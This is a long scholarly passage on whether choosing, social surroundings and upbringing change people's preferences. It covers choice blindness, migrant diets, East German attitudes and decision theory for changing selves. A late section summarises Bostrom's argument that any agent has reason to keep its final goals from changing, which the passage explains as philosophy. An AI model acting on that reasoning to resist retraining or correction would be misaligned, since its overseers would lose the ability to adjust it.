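More than fifty years later, Chen and Risen pointed out in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that ratings would spread even if nobody's preferences changed. Their argument needs only two plausible assumptions: ratings are an imperfect measure of how much people like things, and people's choices depend at least partly on what they like.

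Suppose 100 people give both a Kenyan and a Colombian coffee 7 out of 10. Fifty of them really like the Kenyan at 8 and the Colombian at 6, and the other fifty have the opposite tastes, but errors in their ratings have hidden this. When they choose, 80 take the coffee they like more and 20 take the other. They then rate both coffees again, and this time the errors cancel out on average. The average ratings are

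- chosen coffee: 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.6
- rejected coffee: 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 8 = 6.4

The ratings have spread by 1.2 points, though everyone likes both coffees exactly as much as before. The gap comes from sorting the coffees into "chosen" and "rejected", because the choice reveals which coffee each person already liked more.

Brehm had a comparison group rate everything twice without choosing, but this didn't solve the problem. Researchers who used such a group usually left out people who chose the product they had first rated lower, about a quarter of those who chose. The comparison group still included people who would have made that choice, and their second ratings tended to shift in favor of the product they had first rated lower.

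The same mistake can occur without any ratings. In an experiment that Chen and Risen discuss, four-year-olds chose between two things they seemed to like equally, then between the one they had rejected (B) and a third (C). Only 37 percent picked B over C, compared with 53 percent of children who hadn't made the first choice. We would expect about a third to pick B even if their tastes never changed, so the result doesn't show that rejecting B made children like it less. Of the six ways to rank three things, three put the chosen one (A) above B: ABC, ACB and CAB. B is above C only in the first.

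Chen and Risen also gave a general proof. Alós-Ferrer and Shi show in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* that the proof is wrong as stated, though they recover a version of it. The problem doesn't depend on the proof. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated people with fixed preferences and found that their ratings spread anyway. The ratings spread more after hard choices than after easy ones, because we learn little from an easy choice that we didn't already know from the first ratings. So dissonance isn't needed to explain this pattern either, which had seemed to support the dissonance theory.

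### Removing the artefact

One solution is to have some people choose only after they have rated everything twice. In the coffee example, their ratings would also spread by 1.2 points, but choosing couldn't have caused this because they hadn't chosen yet. If ratings spread further among people who choose after the first rating and before the second, the extra spread must come from choosing.

Chen and Risen tested this with students who ranked 15 art prints twice. Each student also chose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. The table shows how many places the chosen print rose plus how many the rejected one fell.

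| | Chose between the rankings | Chose after both rankings |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment (80 students) | 2.20 | 1.75 |
| Second experiment (100 students) | 1.94 | 0.94 |

In the first experiment, the difference between the groups could easily have been due to chance. But students made twelve choices and expected only one of the chosen prints as a prize, so they may have had little to justify to themselves. In the second experiment, students expected to get the print they chose, and the difference was larger, though still not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

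A second solution is to make sure that choices don't reveal what people like. If the 100 coffee drinkers had chosen at random, the chosen and rejected coffees would both have averaged 7 the second time. In an experiment by Sharot and two colleagues (2010), people rated holiday destinations and then chose between pairs of them that, they were told, flashed up too fast to read. The screen actually showed nonsense. People rated a destination higher than before after learning that they had "chosen" it, but not when a computer had made the choice. Critics have objected that picking without comparing anything is hardly a choice.

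Izuma and Murayama combined the four suitable studies they could find and estimated that choosing shifts ratings by 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier analysis of studies with the flaw. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (2021), Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman combined 43 corrected studies with 2,191 people and estimated an effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49). They found no evidence that unpublished null results explained the effect. Choosing therefore seems to affect how people rate things, but by less than psychologists used to think.

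Choosing a thing may not make people like it more in every setting. *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021) reports a large online experiment on risky decisions that found no support for the effect. *When Not Choosing Leads to Not Liking* reports a similar effect in babies who can't yet talk, so it may not depend on sophisticated self-justification.

### Arguing for something one opposes

Psychologists have also tested dissonance theory by getting people to act against their opinions, a method called induced compliance. A student who opposes higher tuition fees might write an essay in favour of them. According to the theory, she will feel more dissonance if she was free to refuse, because she can't tell herself that she had to write it, and this should make her more favourable to higher fees. In a 1983 experiment with ten people per group, free choice had a very large effect of 2.4 standard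 deviations.

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues repeated the experiment in 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants (*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, 2024). Some wrote in favour of an unpopular university policy, usually higher fees, after a reminder that they could refuse. Others wrote the same kind of essay without the reminder, and a third group could refuse but wrote about something neutral. Everyone then rated the policy from 1 to 9.

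| | Felt free to refuse (1–9) | Support for the policy (1–9) |
|---|---|---|
| Essay for the policy, reminded of choice | 6.50 | 2.60 |
| Essay for the policy, not reminded | 4.44 | 2.66 |
| Neutral essay, reminded of choice | 6.91 | 2.14 |

The reminder made students feel freer but had no detectable effect on their opinions. Writing in favour of the policy had a small effect, 0.26 standard deviations, compared with writing the neutral essay. Discomfort doesn't seem to explain this effect, because among students who wrote for the policy after the reminder, those who felt more uncomfortable supported the policy less. Students who wrote for the policy may have found some of their own arguments convincing. In that case, their beliefs about fees changed, and this changed their preferences.

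This result weakens the case that dissonance explains what Enisman and colleagues found. It doesn't contradict their findings, which came from studies where people chose between options.

### Choice blindness

The psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall used a card trick to separate what people choose from what they believe they chose. They showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces, asked which face was more attractive, and handed over the chosen photograph so that people could explain their choice. Sometimes they secretly handed over the other one. Most people didn't notice, and explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down. Some praised earrings that the woman they had actually chosen wasn't wearing. Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness.

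People also often fail to notice when a taste or smell they chose is switched for another. Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011), in *Preference Change through Choice*, describe a supermarket stall where shoppers compared two jams or two teas and then sampled their favourite again. A hidden second compartment in the jar let the experimenters serve the other one instead. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches. Even when one jam was cinnamon-apple and the other bitter grapefruit, they missed more than half.

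In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) tested whether secretly switching people's choices affects what they choose later. Forty people chose between 15 pairs of faces, with three of their choices switched, and later chose between the same pairs again. They picked the same face as before 93.3 percent of the time when there had been no switch. After a switch, they picked the face they had originally chosen only 56.6 percent of the time, or 43.8 percent if they hadn't noticed the switch. When they rated each face separately at the end, the originally chosen face scored 1.2 points higher than the other in unswitched pairs, but only 0.2 points higher in switched pairs.

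Chen and Risen's artefact can't explain this, because people's first choices were evidence that they liked the other face more. Mere exposure probably doesn't explain it either. In a second experiment, people who looked at the rejected face for ten seconds without being deceived repeated their first choice 78.3 percent of the time, compared with about 61 percent for people who had been deceived.

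So believing that one has chosen something, rather than actually choosing it, seems to make people like it more. Johansson and colleagues favour self-perception theory, on which people work out what they like partly by observing what they do. If Ruth believes she picked the Colombian coffee, she infers that she must like it. This is preference discovery gone wrong, and it gives her a new belief about herself but not yet a new want. But if she then enjoys the Colombian more when she drinks it, a false belief has helped to produce a real liking. A Humean can accept that, as long as Ruth didn't reason her way to the liking itself.

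### The case against stored preferences

Some psychologists conclude that people often form a preference when asked for one, rather than recalling one they already had. On this view, when a waiter asks Ruth for her order, she decides how much she wants coffee based on whatever comes to mind, including her memory of what she ordered last time.

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found some of the best evidence for this view by studying preference reversals. Suppose one bet offers a 90 percent chance of $10 and another a 10 percent chance of $90, so each pays $9 on average. Many people choose the first but would demand more money to sell the second. If they had a single stored value for each bet, choosing and pricing should give the same ranking. A plausible explanation is that people think more about the chance of winning when they choose and more about the size of the prize when they set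 a price.

Johansson, Hall and Nick Chater describe other cases. People who first think about the digits of their social security number will pay very different amounts for the same bottle of wine, depending on the digits. When a survey asked about the most important thing in life, 61.5 percent chose preparing their children for it from a list of answers, but only 4.6 percent gave a similar answer when there was no list. A few weeks before Sweden's 2010 election, researchers secretly reversed voters' answers to questions about campaign issues. Most defended the reversed answers, and afterwards 10 percent switched their voting intention from one coalition to the other and 22 percent became undecided.

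This view can also explain why people are usually consistent. Experiments on pain suggest that people have little idea how much money it is worth to avoid a given pain, but reliably pay more to avoid the worse of two. They may also remember an arbitrary first choice, take it as a sign of what they like, and repeat it. Even if Ruth has ordered coffee every morning for twelve years, she may not have preferred it before the first morning.

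### The case for stable preferences

The students in Chen and Risen's experiments ranked the prints fairly consistently even before choosing between any of them. In the first experiment, among students who ranked the prints twice before choosing, the average correlation between the two rankings was 0.86, and 36 of 40 chose the print they had placed higher in the second ranking. This suggests that both rankings measured something fairly stable. But the rankings were minutes apart, so this doesn't show that preferences last for years.

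Choice blindness provides evidence that people had preferences before they chose. When there was no switch, people stuck with the face they believed they had chosen 93.3 percent of the time. After a switch they didn't notice, they did so only 56.2 percent of the time, though the two rates should have been the same if only that belief mattered. Whatever had attracted them to the face they had originally chosen still had an effect. The gap between the two rates may understate this effect, since people probably notice a switch more easily when they have a strong preference.

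Manipulated preferences may not last. Johansson and colleagues quote the marketing researcher Itamar Simonson, who thinks that preferences produced by how a question is asked "often leave no trace" in later decisions. Some tastes also form without any choice, as with the babies who showed less aversion to carrot-flavoured cereal because of what their mothers drank during pregnancy.

A defender of constructed preferences could reply that people build similar preferences each time because they start from similar materials. Ruth's enjoyment of bitterness could make her rank espresso above tea every morning without any stored ranking. That is a good reply, but it implies that something about her tastes is stable and helps predict what she will choose. The evidence against stored preferences is most convincing for prices, unfamiliar gambles and survey answers, where people have to turn vague feelings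 into a number or a ranking, and much less convincing for whether Ruth enjoys coffee.

### What would show that choosing creates a preference

Researchers could let people choose between two covered cups of unfamiliar juice and secretly decide at random which juice each person believes she picked. In a comparison group, people would know that a computer had picked for them. Everyone would rate both juices beforehand and drink the same amount of each, so differences in exposure couldn't affect the result.

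A month later, the researchers would tell half of the people who thought they had chosen that the choice was rigged. Everyone would then taste both juices again, unlabelled and mixed in with several others, and choose one to drink in private. If the people who had been told still preferred the juice they once thought they had picked, believing they had chosen it would have created a preference that no longer depended on that belief. If the preference disappeared as soon as they learned the truth, they had probably only drawn a mistaken conclusion about what they liked.

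Even a lasting effect wouldn't show that all preferences come from choosing. To show that, a study would have to find that once we know which juice people believed they had picked, their first ratings don't help predict which one they preferred a month later.

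## How social surroundings shape preferences

Nobody chooses where to grow up, and people from different places like different things. Ruth might love coffee because she lived among coffee drinkers. Her surroundings could instead have changed what she drinks without changing what she wants. Coffee may have been cheap there, she may have learned where to find a good one, or she may have expected odd looks if she asked for tea. People who believe that basic tastes stay fixed will look for explanations like these. To test them, researchers need people whose surroundings differ for reasons unrelated to their tastes, or people who grew up in different places and now live in the same one.

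### People who move

Migrants pay the same prices as their new neighbours but have different past experiences. In *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, Bronnenberg, Dube and Gentzkow (2012) combined the life histories of some 38,000 American households with records of the packaged goods they bought. When people moved to another state, their purchases immediately shifted about 60 percent of the way from the old state's buying habits to the new state's. Closing half of the remaining gap took more than 20 years.

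Suppose Ruth moves from a state where a coffee brand has 60 percent of sales to one where it has 20 percent. On these figures, the brand's share of her coffee purchases would drop immediately from 60 to 36 percent, then take over two decades to reach 28 percent. Prices, advertising and what the shops stock can explain the sudden drop, but not why she still buys differently from her neighbours, who use the same shops.

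The study therefore shows that present circumstances don't explain everything, but it doesn't rule out fixed tastes. Stigler and Becker could say that Ruth has built up consumption capital in her old brand. Or, like some players in Delaney and colleagues' experiment, she may underrate the new brand and so never try it. That seems unlikely, since the coffee is cheap and she has walked past it for 20 years, but the purchase records can't exclude it.

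Food choices in India are a harder test because hungry people lose more by sticking to what they like. Atkin (2016), in *The Caloric Costs of Culture*, used surveys from 1983 and 1987–88 that covered 240,000 households and 169 foods. Tastes differed sharply between states. People in Kerala ate 13 times as much rice as wheat, while people in Punjab ate 10 times as much wheat as rice, though the relative price of the two grains was similar in both states. In about 6 percent of households, the husband or wife came from another state, and Atkin compared these households with others in the same village or city block.

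Migrant households got 1.6 percent fewer calories than their neighbours for the same spending on food. The gap was 7.2 percent when both husband and wife were migrants and the typical diet of their home state was a relatively expensive way to buy calories. Even among households far below the recommended intake, such couples got about 5 percent fewer calories. The quarter of migrants whose tastes best suited local prices got 2.1 percent more than their neighbours.

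Atkin then tested two explanations other than taste. Migrants may not know about cheap local foods, or may not know how to cook them well. Either problem should disappear with time. Among households whose latest migrant had arrived at least 20 years earlier, the average calorie loss did disappear, but those whose home diet was expensive locally still got 1.7 percent fewer calories. Literate households should also have learned about local food more easily, but their loss was larger.

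The best evidence comes from couples in which only one person had moved. Women usually bought and cooked the food, so if ignorance or a lack of recipes explained the calorie loss, it should have been larger when the wife was the migrant. Among couples with ill-suited tastes, the loss was 1.9 percent when only the wife had migrated and 3.3 percent when only the husband had. Atkin attributes this to husbands having more say in what the family ate, so that their tastes affected its diet more.

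This makes it unlikely that information and cooking skill explain the whole difference. A defender of fixed tastes can still argue that eating rice in childhood builds up consumption capital, but as with Ruth's stomach bug, that would mean little more than liking rice. Beliefs may matter too, since Atkin's idea of food culture includes religious taboos. A Hindu who avoids beef because he thinks eating it is wrong might eat it if he changed his mind, but it is harder to think of a belief that a Punjabi would have to give up to prefer rice.

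### Upbringing

East Germans lived under a communist regime from 1945 to 1990. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007), in *Goodbye Lenin (or Not?)*, compared their opinions with those of West Germans after reunification. They used a large survey that asked whether the state or private individuals should provide financial security for groups such as families and the unemployed. East Germans were more in favour of the state than West Germans were, and the difference was largest for older East Germans, who had lived under communism for longer.

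East Germans were also poorer, so they might have favoured state support because they expected to gain more from it. In the working paper, *Good bye Lenin (or not?)* (2005), the difference remained after the two economists controlled for economic incentives, and they calculated that it would take one to two generations to disappear. That estimate now looks too short. According to *Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (2023), East Germans still wanted more redistribution 27 years after reunification, and the two sides were converging more slowly than before. Germans born in the 1990s grew up after communism ended, but those with at least one East German parent were also more likely to favour state support.

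This evidence doesn't rule out fixed tastes. Everyone may want security equally, while East Germans have more confidence that the state can provide it. NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences* reports two possible causes suggested by Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln: schools taught the virtues of communism, or people got used to a large public sector. Lessons at school could work entirely through beliefs. Getting used to a public sector sounds more like habit, but people can also get used to it by learning that it provides for them.

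The comparison has another weakness, whether or not tastes are fixed. Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020), in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, argue that the two populations already differed before communism. The border followed old provincial boundaries, not the line where the armies stopped. In the December 1924 election, the Communist Party won 5.0 percent of the vote in counties that would later be in the West and 9.9 percent in those that would be in the East. Left-wing parties as a whole won 25.4 and 40.6 percent. About a fifth of East Germans then left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and people who disliked communism had more reason to go. The larger gap among older people doesn't settle whether communism changed preferences, because older people were also closer to the pre-war differences.

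Random assignment avoids this problem. In *The Formation of Prosociality* (2020), Fabian Kosse and colleagues studied a German programme that pairs primary-school children with volunteer mentors, mostly university students. They randomly chose just over a third of about 600 children from disadvantaged families to be offered a mentor. For a year, the pairs met about once a week to cook, play or go on outings. The researchers measured prosociality, or concern for others, by combining how much the children shared with other children in games with real rewards, how much they said they trusted people, and how their mothers described their everyday behaviour. Children in the mentoring group became more prosocial than the rest, and the difference remained two years after the programme ended.

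So the children's surroundings caused the change, and a wish to please the mentor can hardly explain why it lasted. It is less clear whether the children came to value other people's welfare for its own sake. Trust is at least partly a belief about how other people will behave. A child who has spent a year with a kind stranger has learned something about strangers, and may also have learned what adults expect when they hand her something to share. Sharing with a child she will never meet is better evidence of a new want than her answers about trust. But to rule out the possibility that the children's tastes stayed fixed and only their beliefs changed, researchers would have to show that mentored children share more than other children with the same expectations.

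### What other people like

Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published a randomised experiment in 2006, *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. More than 14,000 visitors to a website could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download any they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how many earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song.

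Every world started with the same songs and no downloads, but different songs became hits in different worlds. The song "Lockdown" came first in one world and fortieth in another. Among visitors who couldn't see any download counts, it ranked twenty-sixth. The songs these visitors liked best rarely did badly anywhere, and the ones they liked least rarely did well, but those in between could rank almost anywhere. Popular songs were also further ahead of unpopular ones when people could see the counts.

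The download counts may have affected which songs people tried first without changing which ones they liked. Few people want to listen to 48 unknown songs, and other people's downloads are a reasonable guide to quality. Coco Krumme and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the data in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* and found that the counts affected which songs people listened to, but mattered little for whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it.

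Of these studies, this one is the most consistent with the view that tastes are fixed. The visitors could have had the same tastes in every world and ended up with different music because they happened to hear different songs. Over a longer period, people may come to like a song because they keep hearing it, so a few early downloads could eventually make tastes differ between two worlds. The experiment was too short to show such an effect.

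### Investors who remember a crash

Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel (2011), in *Depression Babies*, asked whether people who have lived through bad years for shares invest differently afterwards. They used American surveys of household finances from 1960 to 2007. For each person, they calculated an average of the stock market's returns over her lifetime, with a weight for the return *k* years ago proportional to

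(age − *k*)^λ

They estimated λ from the data. When λ is positive, recent years count more than distant ones. If λ is 1, for example, last year's return has a weight of 6.7 percent in a 30-year-old's average and 3.3 percent in a 60-year-old's, so a crash last year affects the younger person's average twice as much.

People who had lived through worse stock returns were less likely to own shares, and those who did own shares put less of their money into them. Current prices can't explain the difference, since people of different ages face the same market in any given year. But an investor who avoids shares after a crash may expect lower returns, or she may expect the same returns as before and dislike risk more.

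In a standard model, the share of her savings that an investor puts into stocks is

(expected extra return) / (risk aversion × variance)

where the extra return is what she expects stocks to earn above a safe investment. Suppose she expects 6 percent extra, the variance is 0.04 and her risk aversion is 3. She invests 0.06 / (3 × 0.04), or half of her savings. If a crash halves the return she expects, she invests a quarter. If it doubles her risk aversion instead, she also invests a quarter. This is the identification problem again, with money instead of picnic drinks.

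Malmendier and Nagel looked for evidence that would distinguish changes in preferences from changes in beliefs. People with worse experiences said they were less willing to take financial risks, which could reflect either a change in preference or a belief that risks seldom pay off. They were also more pessimistic about future returns, so beliefs account for at least part of the effect. Bad experiences with bonds made people less likely to hold bonds. If a crash made people more averse to risk in general, we would expect them to avoid all kinds of risky investments, not mainly the kind that had done badly.

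That favours an explanation based on beliefs, though not conclusively, because a person could come to dislike shares in particular, much as the children in Bernstein's experiment came to dislike Mapletoff but not ice cream in general. The fixed-taste explanation is possible here too, and probably accounts for a good part of what happened.

### Coming to want what one can get

The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu thought that social class shapes what people like, not just what they can afford. In *Distinction* (1979), he drew on surveys of about 1,200 people in France in the 1960s. Teachers in higher education were far more likely than manual workers to name Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier* among their favourite pieces, while the reverse was true of *The Blue Danube*. Bourdieu explained such patterns by the *habitus*, a set of lasting dispositions that people acquire from the conditions they grow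 up in and then experience as natural taste.

Part of Bourdieu's account resembles Stigler and Becker's. Families and schools give some children "cultural capital", including the knowledge needed to understand a fugue. Bourdieu added that tastes distinguish people from those below them socially, so a piece of music may lose its appeal to the educated once everyone likes it. An economist could say that the educated want status and that the piece no longer provides it. Bourdieu didn't think they usually calculated this, but a preference can derive from another want without anyone working out the connection each time.

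Bourdieu's account of working-class taste is harder to translate. He thought that people who can afford only cheap, filling food come to like it and to find delicate food pretentious, and that they may keep these tastes even when they can afford something else. If he was right, income and prices can shape a taste that lasts after they change. Atkin's migrants, who kept buying the staples of the state they had left, are better evidence for this than Bourdieu's surveys. The surveys show that class and taste are correlated, but not which experiences produced the taste.

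In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster called a preference adaptive when it has adjusted to what is available. The title refers to the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and declares that they are sour. The fable is a bad example of a changed taste, because the fox still likes sweet grapes and has only acquired a convenient belief about these ones. A purer case would be a fox who admits that the grapes are sweet but no longer cares for sweet things.

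In Elster's account, the fox adapts without noticing, because wanting what he can't have is unpleasant. Elster distinguished adaptation from learning and from character planning, in which people deliberately shape their own wants, as the Stoics recommended. A fox who plans his character might train himself to enjoy the blackberries he can reach. Elster thought that adaptation more often makes people think less of what they can't have, whereas character planning leads them to value the options they do have.

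| | Why the fox stopped wanting the grapes | What he does if the vine drops within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | He couldn't reach them | Wants them again |
| Learning | He ate some and disliked them | Leaves them alone |
| Character planning | He decided to be content without them | Keeps to his decision, or reconsiders it |

Lowering the vine to see whether the fox wants the grapes is a useful test, but it can miss adaptive preferences that have become lasting. After eating only blackberries for 20 years, the fox may still prefer them when he can reach the grapes, even though his taste for them began as adaptation. East Germans may have come to favour a large state partly because it was the only kind they could have, and their preference outlasted the regime. Someone who saw only the later preference would think it came from learning. Such changes also make it unclear whether to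 judge the fox's life by his old preferences or his new ones. In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve finds this difficulty in any attempt to measure welfare by how far people's preferences are satisfied.

### Doing what a person like oneself would do

All these explanations assume that people have wants, whether or not their surroundings change those wants. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, try to do without that assumption. They compare the human mind to a large language model, a computer program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. On their theory, a person acts by completing a pattern, as if answering the question "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" The answer depends on her memories, the context and which of her identities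 is active.

Ruth orders espresso at the laboratory, where she is a young scientist among espresso drinkers, and takes tea at her grandmother's house, where she is a granddaughter. Neither choice requires a stored ranking of coffee and tea, so an economist would have no basis for inferring one from her behaviour. At first she may have to remind herself that people at the laboratory drink espresso. Leibo and colleagues think explicit rules like this guide people while they have them in mind, whereas long experience builds implicit norms into memory, where they work automatically. After some years, Ruth would order espresso without thinking about it and would probably call it her taste.

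They accept that prices and rewards affect behaviour, but claim that pattern completion can explain the same facts as theories of utility maximisation, and more simply, because nobody has to specify tastes in advance. That advantage is smaller than it looks, because the people in their theory begin as adults who have already absorbed a culture, including its tastes. They deliberately leave out how a child gets to that point, which is the period the carrot-juice and mentoring experiments cover. Their theory is also open to the objection Stigler and Becker made to appeals to changing tastes, since almost any action is what some sort of person would do in some sort of situation.

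If the theory is right, it challenges Hume's view, because a prediction about what people like us do seems to be a belief, yet here it leads to action without a separate desire. A Humean could reply that Ruth must also want to behave as people like her do, or that a prediction that moves her to order espresso counts as a desire on Smith's definition.

The theory explains what people choose better than what they enjoy. It can explain why Ruth drinks espresso among scientists, but less easily why she stops grimacing when she drinks it alone. It also doesn't obviously explain aversions like the one to Mapletoff, since being sick presumably didn't change the children's idea of what people like them do when offered ice cream.

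## Whether a rational agent should let its own wants change

When Ruth joins the laboratory at 22, she can foresee that a few years among espresso drinkers may change her tastes. That change matters little, but people can also foresee changes in what they care about most, and then they have to decide whether to allow those changes.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian who will inherit large estates in a few years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise not to revoke it even if he asks her to.

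### The case for keeping one's goals

The young Russian judges his future by the goals he has now. By those goals, a middle-aged landowner who wants to keep his estates is an obstacle, however contented he may be. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) generalizes this argument. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it keeps them, because it will still be working towards them later. So it has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals, whatever they are. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity. The argument doesn't apply to derived goals, which an agent should revise whenever it learns of a better means.

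Bostrom thinks an agent's reason to preserve its goals is in a sense more fundamental than its reason to survive. A program that can copy itself doesn't need any particular copy to keep running, as long as something with the same goals does.

The argument has much less force for tastes. At 22 Ruth wants to drink tea, but only because she enjoys it. She doesn't want her older self to keep drinking tea after she stops liking it, so a change of taste would not set back her present goals. Parfit called such desires conditional on their own persistence. The young Russian's desire is unconditional, since he wants the peasants to have the land even if he later stops wanting this.

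Bostrom also describes four situations in which an agent might deliberately change its final goals. First, others may refuse to deal with the agent unless they can see that it values keeping promises for their own sake. Second, others may have preferences about the agent's goals, and it could have reason to satisfy or frustrate those preferences. Third, the agent may want to have certain goals, such as compassion. Fourth, if part of its goal takes up a lot of memory but will hardly ever affect a decision, the agent may do better to delete that part. In all four cases the agent still judges the change by its present goals.

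Humans often seem happy to let their final goals drift. Bostrom suggests that this may be because we don't know exactly what those goals are. If a good espresso shows Ruth that she would have liked coffee all along, she has only changed her beliefs about what she values, and goal-content integrity gives her no reason to avoid that. But he thinks we sometimes willingly change the values themselves. Someone deciding to have a child may predict that she will come to value the child for its own sake, even if she doesn't yet care much about her future child or even like children.

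Bostrom suggests several explanations. The prospective parent may have a final goal of becoming a person who cares about someone else for that person's sake. She may want the experiences and social role of a parent, and the new value comes with them. Or her goals may conflict, and she may want to make them more consistent. If any of these is right, her present goals give her a reason to change. But as with Roberta's unnoticed aversion to suffering, we would want independent evidence that she had such a goal.

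### Choosing an experience one can't imagine

The philosopher L. A. Paul thinks that prospective parents can't compare the options in the usual way. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she calls an experience transformative if it teaches someone something they couldn't learn any other way and changes their core preferences. Her examples include having a first child and becoming a vampire. Paul thinks we normally decide how much we would value an outcome by imagining ourselves living through it. If we can't do this for parenthood, we can't assign it a utility or calculate whether to choose it. We also don't know which preferences we will have afterwards.

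Paul's solution is to base the choice on whether one wants to discover what the experience is like. Someone who has never tasted durian, a strong-smelling fruit, can't know whether she will enjoy it, but she can know whether she wants to find out what it tastes like. Similarly, a person can rationally become a parent because she values discovering what parenthood is like and who she will become. On this view, someone who wants that discovery can rationally let her preferences change, and someone who doesn't can rationally refuse.

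Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa objected in 2015 that we can learn how good an experience is without knowing what it is like, by asking people who have had it. Paul replies that averages over other parents are too coarse to predict how a particular woman will respond, and that an authentic choice requires her to imagine the outcome for herself. But this requirement also counts against Paul's own solution, because a woman who chooses parenthood to discover what it is like hasn't imagined the outcome either. The claim about averages is partly empirical, and Mathony and Messerli found that people mispredict their future happiness about as often for transformative experiences as for ordinary ones.

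A person may also be able to decide without knowing what the experience is like. Reuter and Messerli (2018) illustrate this with someone who gives a weight of 0.4 to her partner's wishes, 0.35 to money and 0.25 to how parenthood will feel. Her partner wants a child, and the two options are equal on money. Without the unknown feeling, having a child scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.575, and not having one scores 0.175. Even if the feeling counted entirely against having a child, not having one would score only 0.425. Paul and two colleagues replied that people may give the feeling a low weight merely because they find it hard to evaluate, in which case the weights are wrong even though the calculation is correct.

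### Learning to value something

Paul treats a transformation as something a person chooses at one moment. In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard describes it as work that can take years. Her example is a student who takes a music class to learn to value music. He can't yet hear what music lovers hear, and he may have to bribe himself with chocolate to reach the end of a symphony.

Callard calls the student's reason for taking the class "proleptic". He acts on a partial grasp of what is good about music, knows that it is partial, and expects to understand better later. He doesn't yet understand the value of music as a music lover does, so that can't be his reason. The grade can't be his only reason either, since he would be disappointed to get an A and still find symphonies dull. On Callard's account, he is learning a value, and it can be rational for him to start before he can say what the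 value is. Ruth's wish to like espresso for the sake of the company is different, because she already knows what she wants from it.

Someone who accepts Bostrom's argument could say that the student has a present goal of becoming a music lover, and the class is a means to it. Callard would reply that this doesn't capture what the student wants. If the class left him enjoying symphonies only as something to fall asleep to, he would think it had failed, though he can't yet describe what success would be like. But a present desire can get its content from other people. The student can want to hear whatever his teacher hears, and that seems enough to explain why he attends every week.

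Callard's account better explains why the change in a music student's wants could be an improvement, but only if music has a value for him to learn. A recruit to a cult might also say that he has only begun to see what is good about it. Callard can answer that the recruit is mistaken, but neither the student nor the recruit can use his existing goals to check whether he is mistaken.

### Giving every self a vote

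In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew treats a person's past, present and possible future selves as a group making a joint decision. Each self assigns utilities to the outcomes, and the person averages them, giving some selves more weight than others. She then uses these averages to choose the option with the highest expected utility.

Suppose Ruth, at 30, is deciding whether to stay in research or retrain as a lawyer. She expects to care much more about money by 45, whichever she chooses. The table shows how much Ruth at 30 and Ruth at 45 each value her spending the coming years in each career.

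| | Research | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth at 20 | 8 | 2 |
| Ruth at 30 | 7 | 4 |
| Ruth at 45 | 3 | 9 |

If she gives these selves weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the results are

- research: 0.1 × 8 + 0.6 × 7 + 0.3 × 3 = 5.9
- law: 0.1 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 9 = 5.3

so she stays in research. With weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, research scores 5.1 and law 6.3, so she retrains. If the weight of her 20-year-old self stays at 0.1, law wins once the weight of her 45-year-old self is above about 0.37.

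Ruth may not know what she will want at 45. Pettigrew would let her use expected values, based partly on what people like her say later in life. If she thinks it equally likely that she will still prefer research by 8 to 5, the last row becomes 5.5 and 7. With the second set of weights, she should stay in research after all, by 6.35 to 5.3. She may also underestimate how much she will change. *Notes on the Self-Manipulation of Taste* (Arielli 2016) cites a survey of 20,000 people who mostly said that their tastes had changed in the past but expected their current tastes to last.

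Pettigrew thinks that rationality sets few strict rules for the weights, but that some weights are more reasonable than others. In his view, Ruth owes something to her past self, whose sacrifices she benefits from. She should also give more weight to a future self who shares more of her memories, beliefs and values. If she despises people who care about money, choosing law to please her 45-year-old self would alienate her from her own decision. Giving weight to shared values brings Pettigrew closer to Bostrom, because a future self's goals then count less the more they differ from her present ones.

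Yoaav Isaacs (2020) objects that we can't average utilities that are on different scales. A person's preferences don't determine whether we should write 3 and 9 in the last row or 0.3 and 0.9. With the second set of weights, law wins by 6.3 to 5.1 if we write 3 and 9, but research wins by 3.75 to 2.25 if we write 0.3 and 0.9, though Ruth's preferences at 45 are exactly the same. One could reply that the selves have some experiences in common. If a day of toothache is equally bad for Ruth at 30 and 45, she can use it to put both sets of utilities on one scale. That is an extra assumption, like Savage's assumption that an outcome is worth the same in every state of the world, but people seem to make such comparisons whenever they save for old age.

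Isaacs thinks that Ruth should use only her present credences and utilities. She could still take her future preferences into account, but only as far as she now cares about satisfying them. On this view, the young Russian may be perfectly rational to restrict what his older self can do. Another option, from Edna Ullmann-Margalit (2006), is for Ruth to ask which preferences she would prefer to have. Pettigrew points out that this second-order preference may change too, so she would again have to decide whether her present or future one should count.

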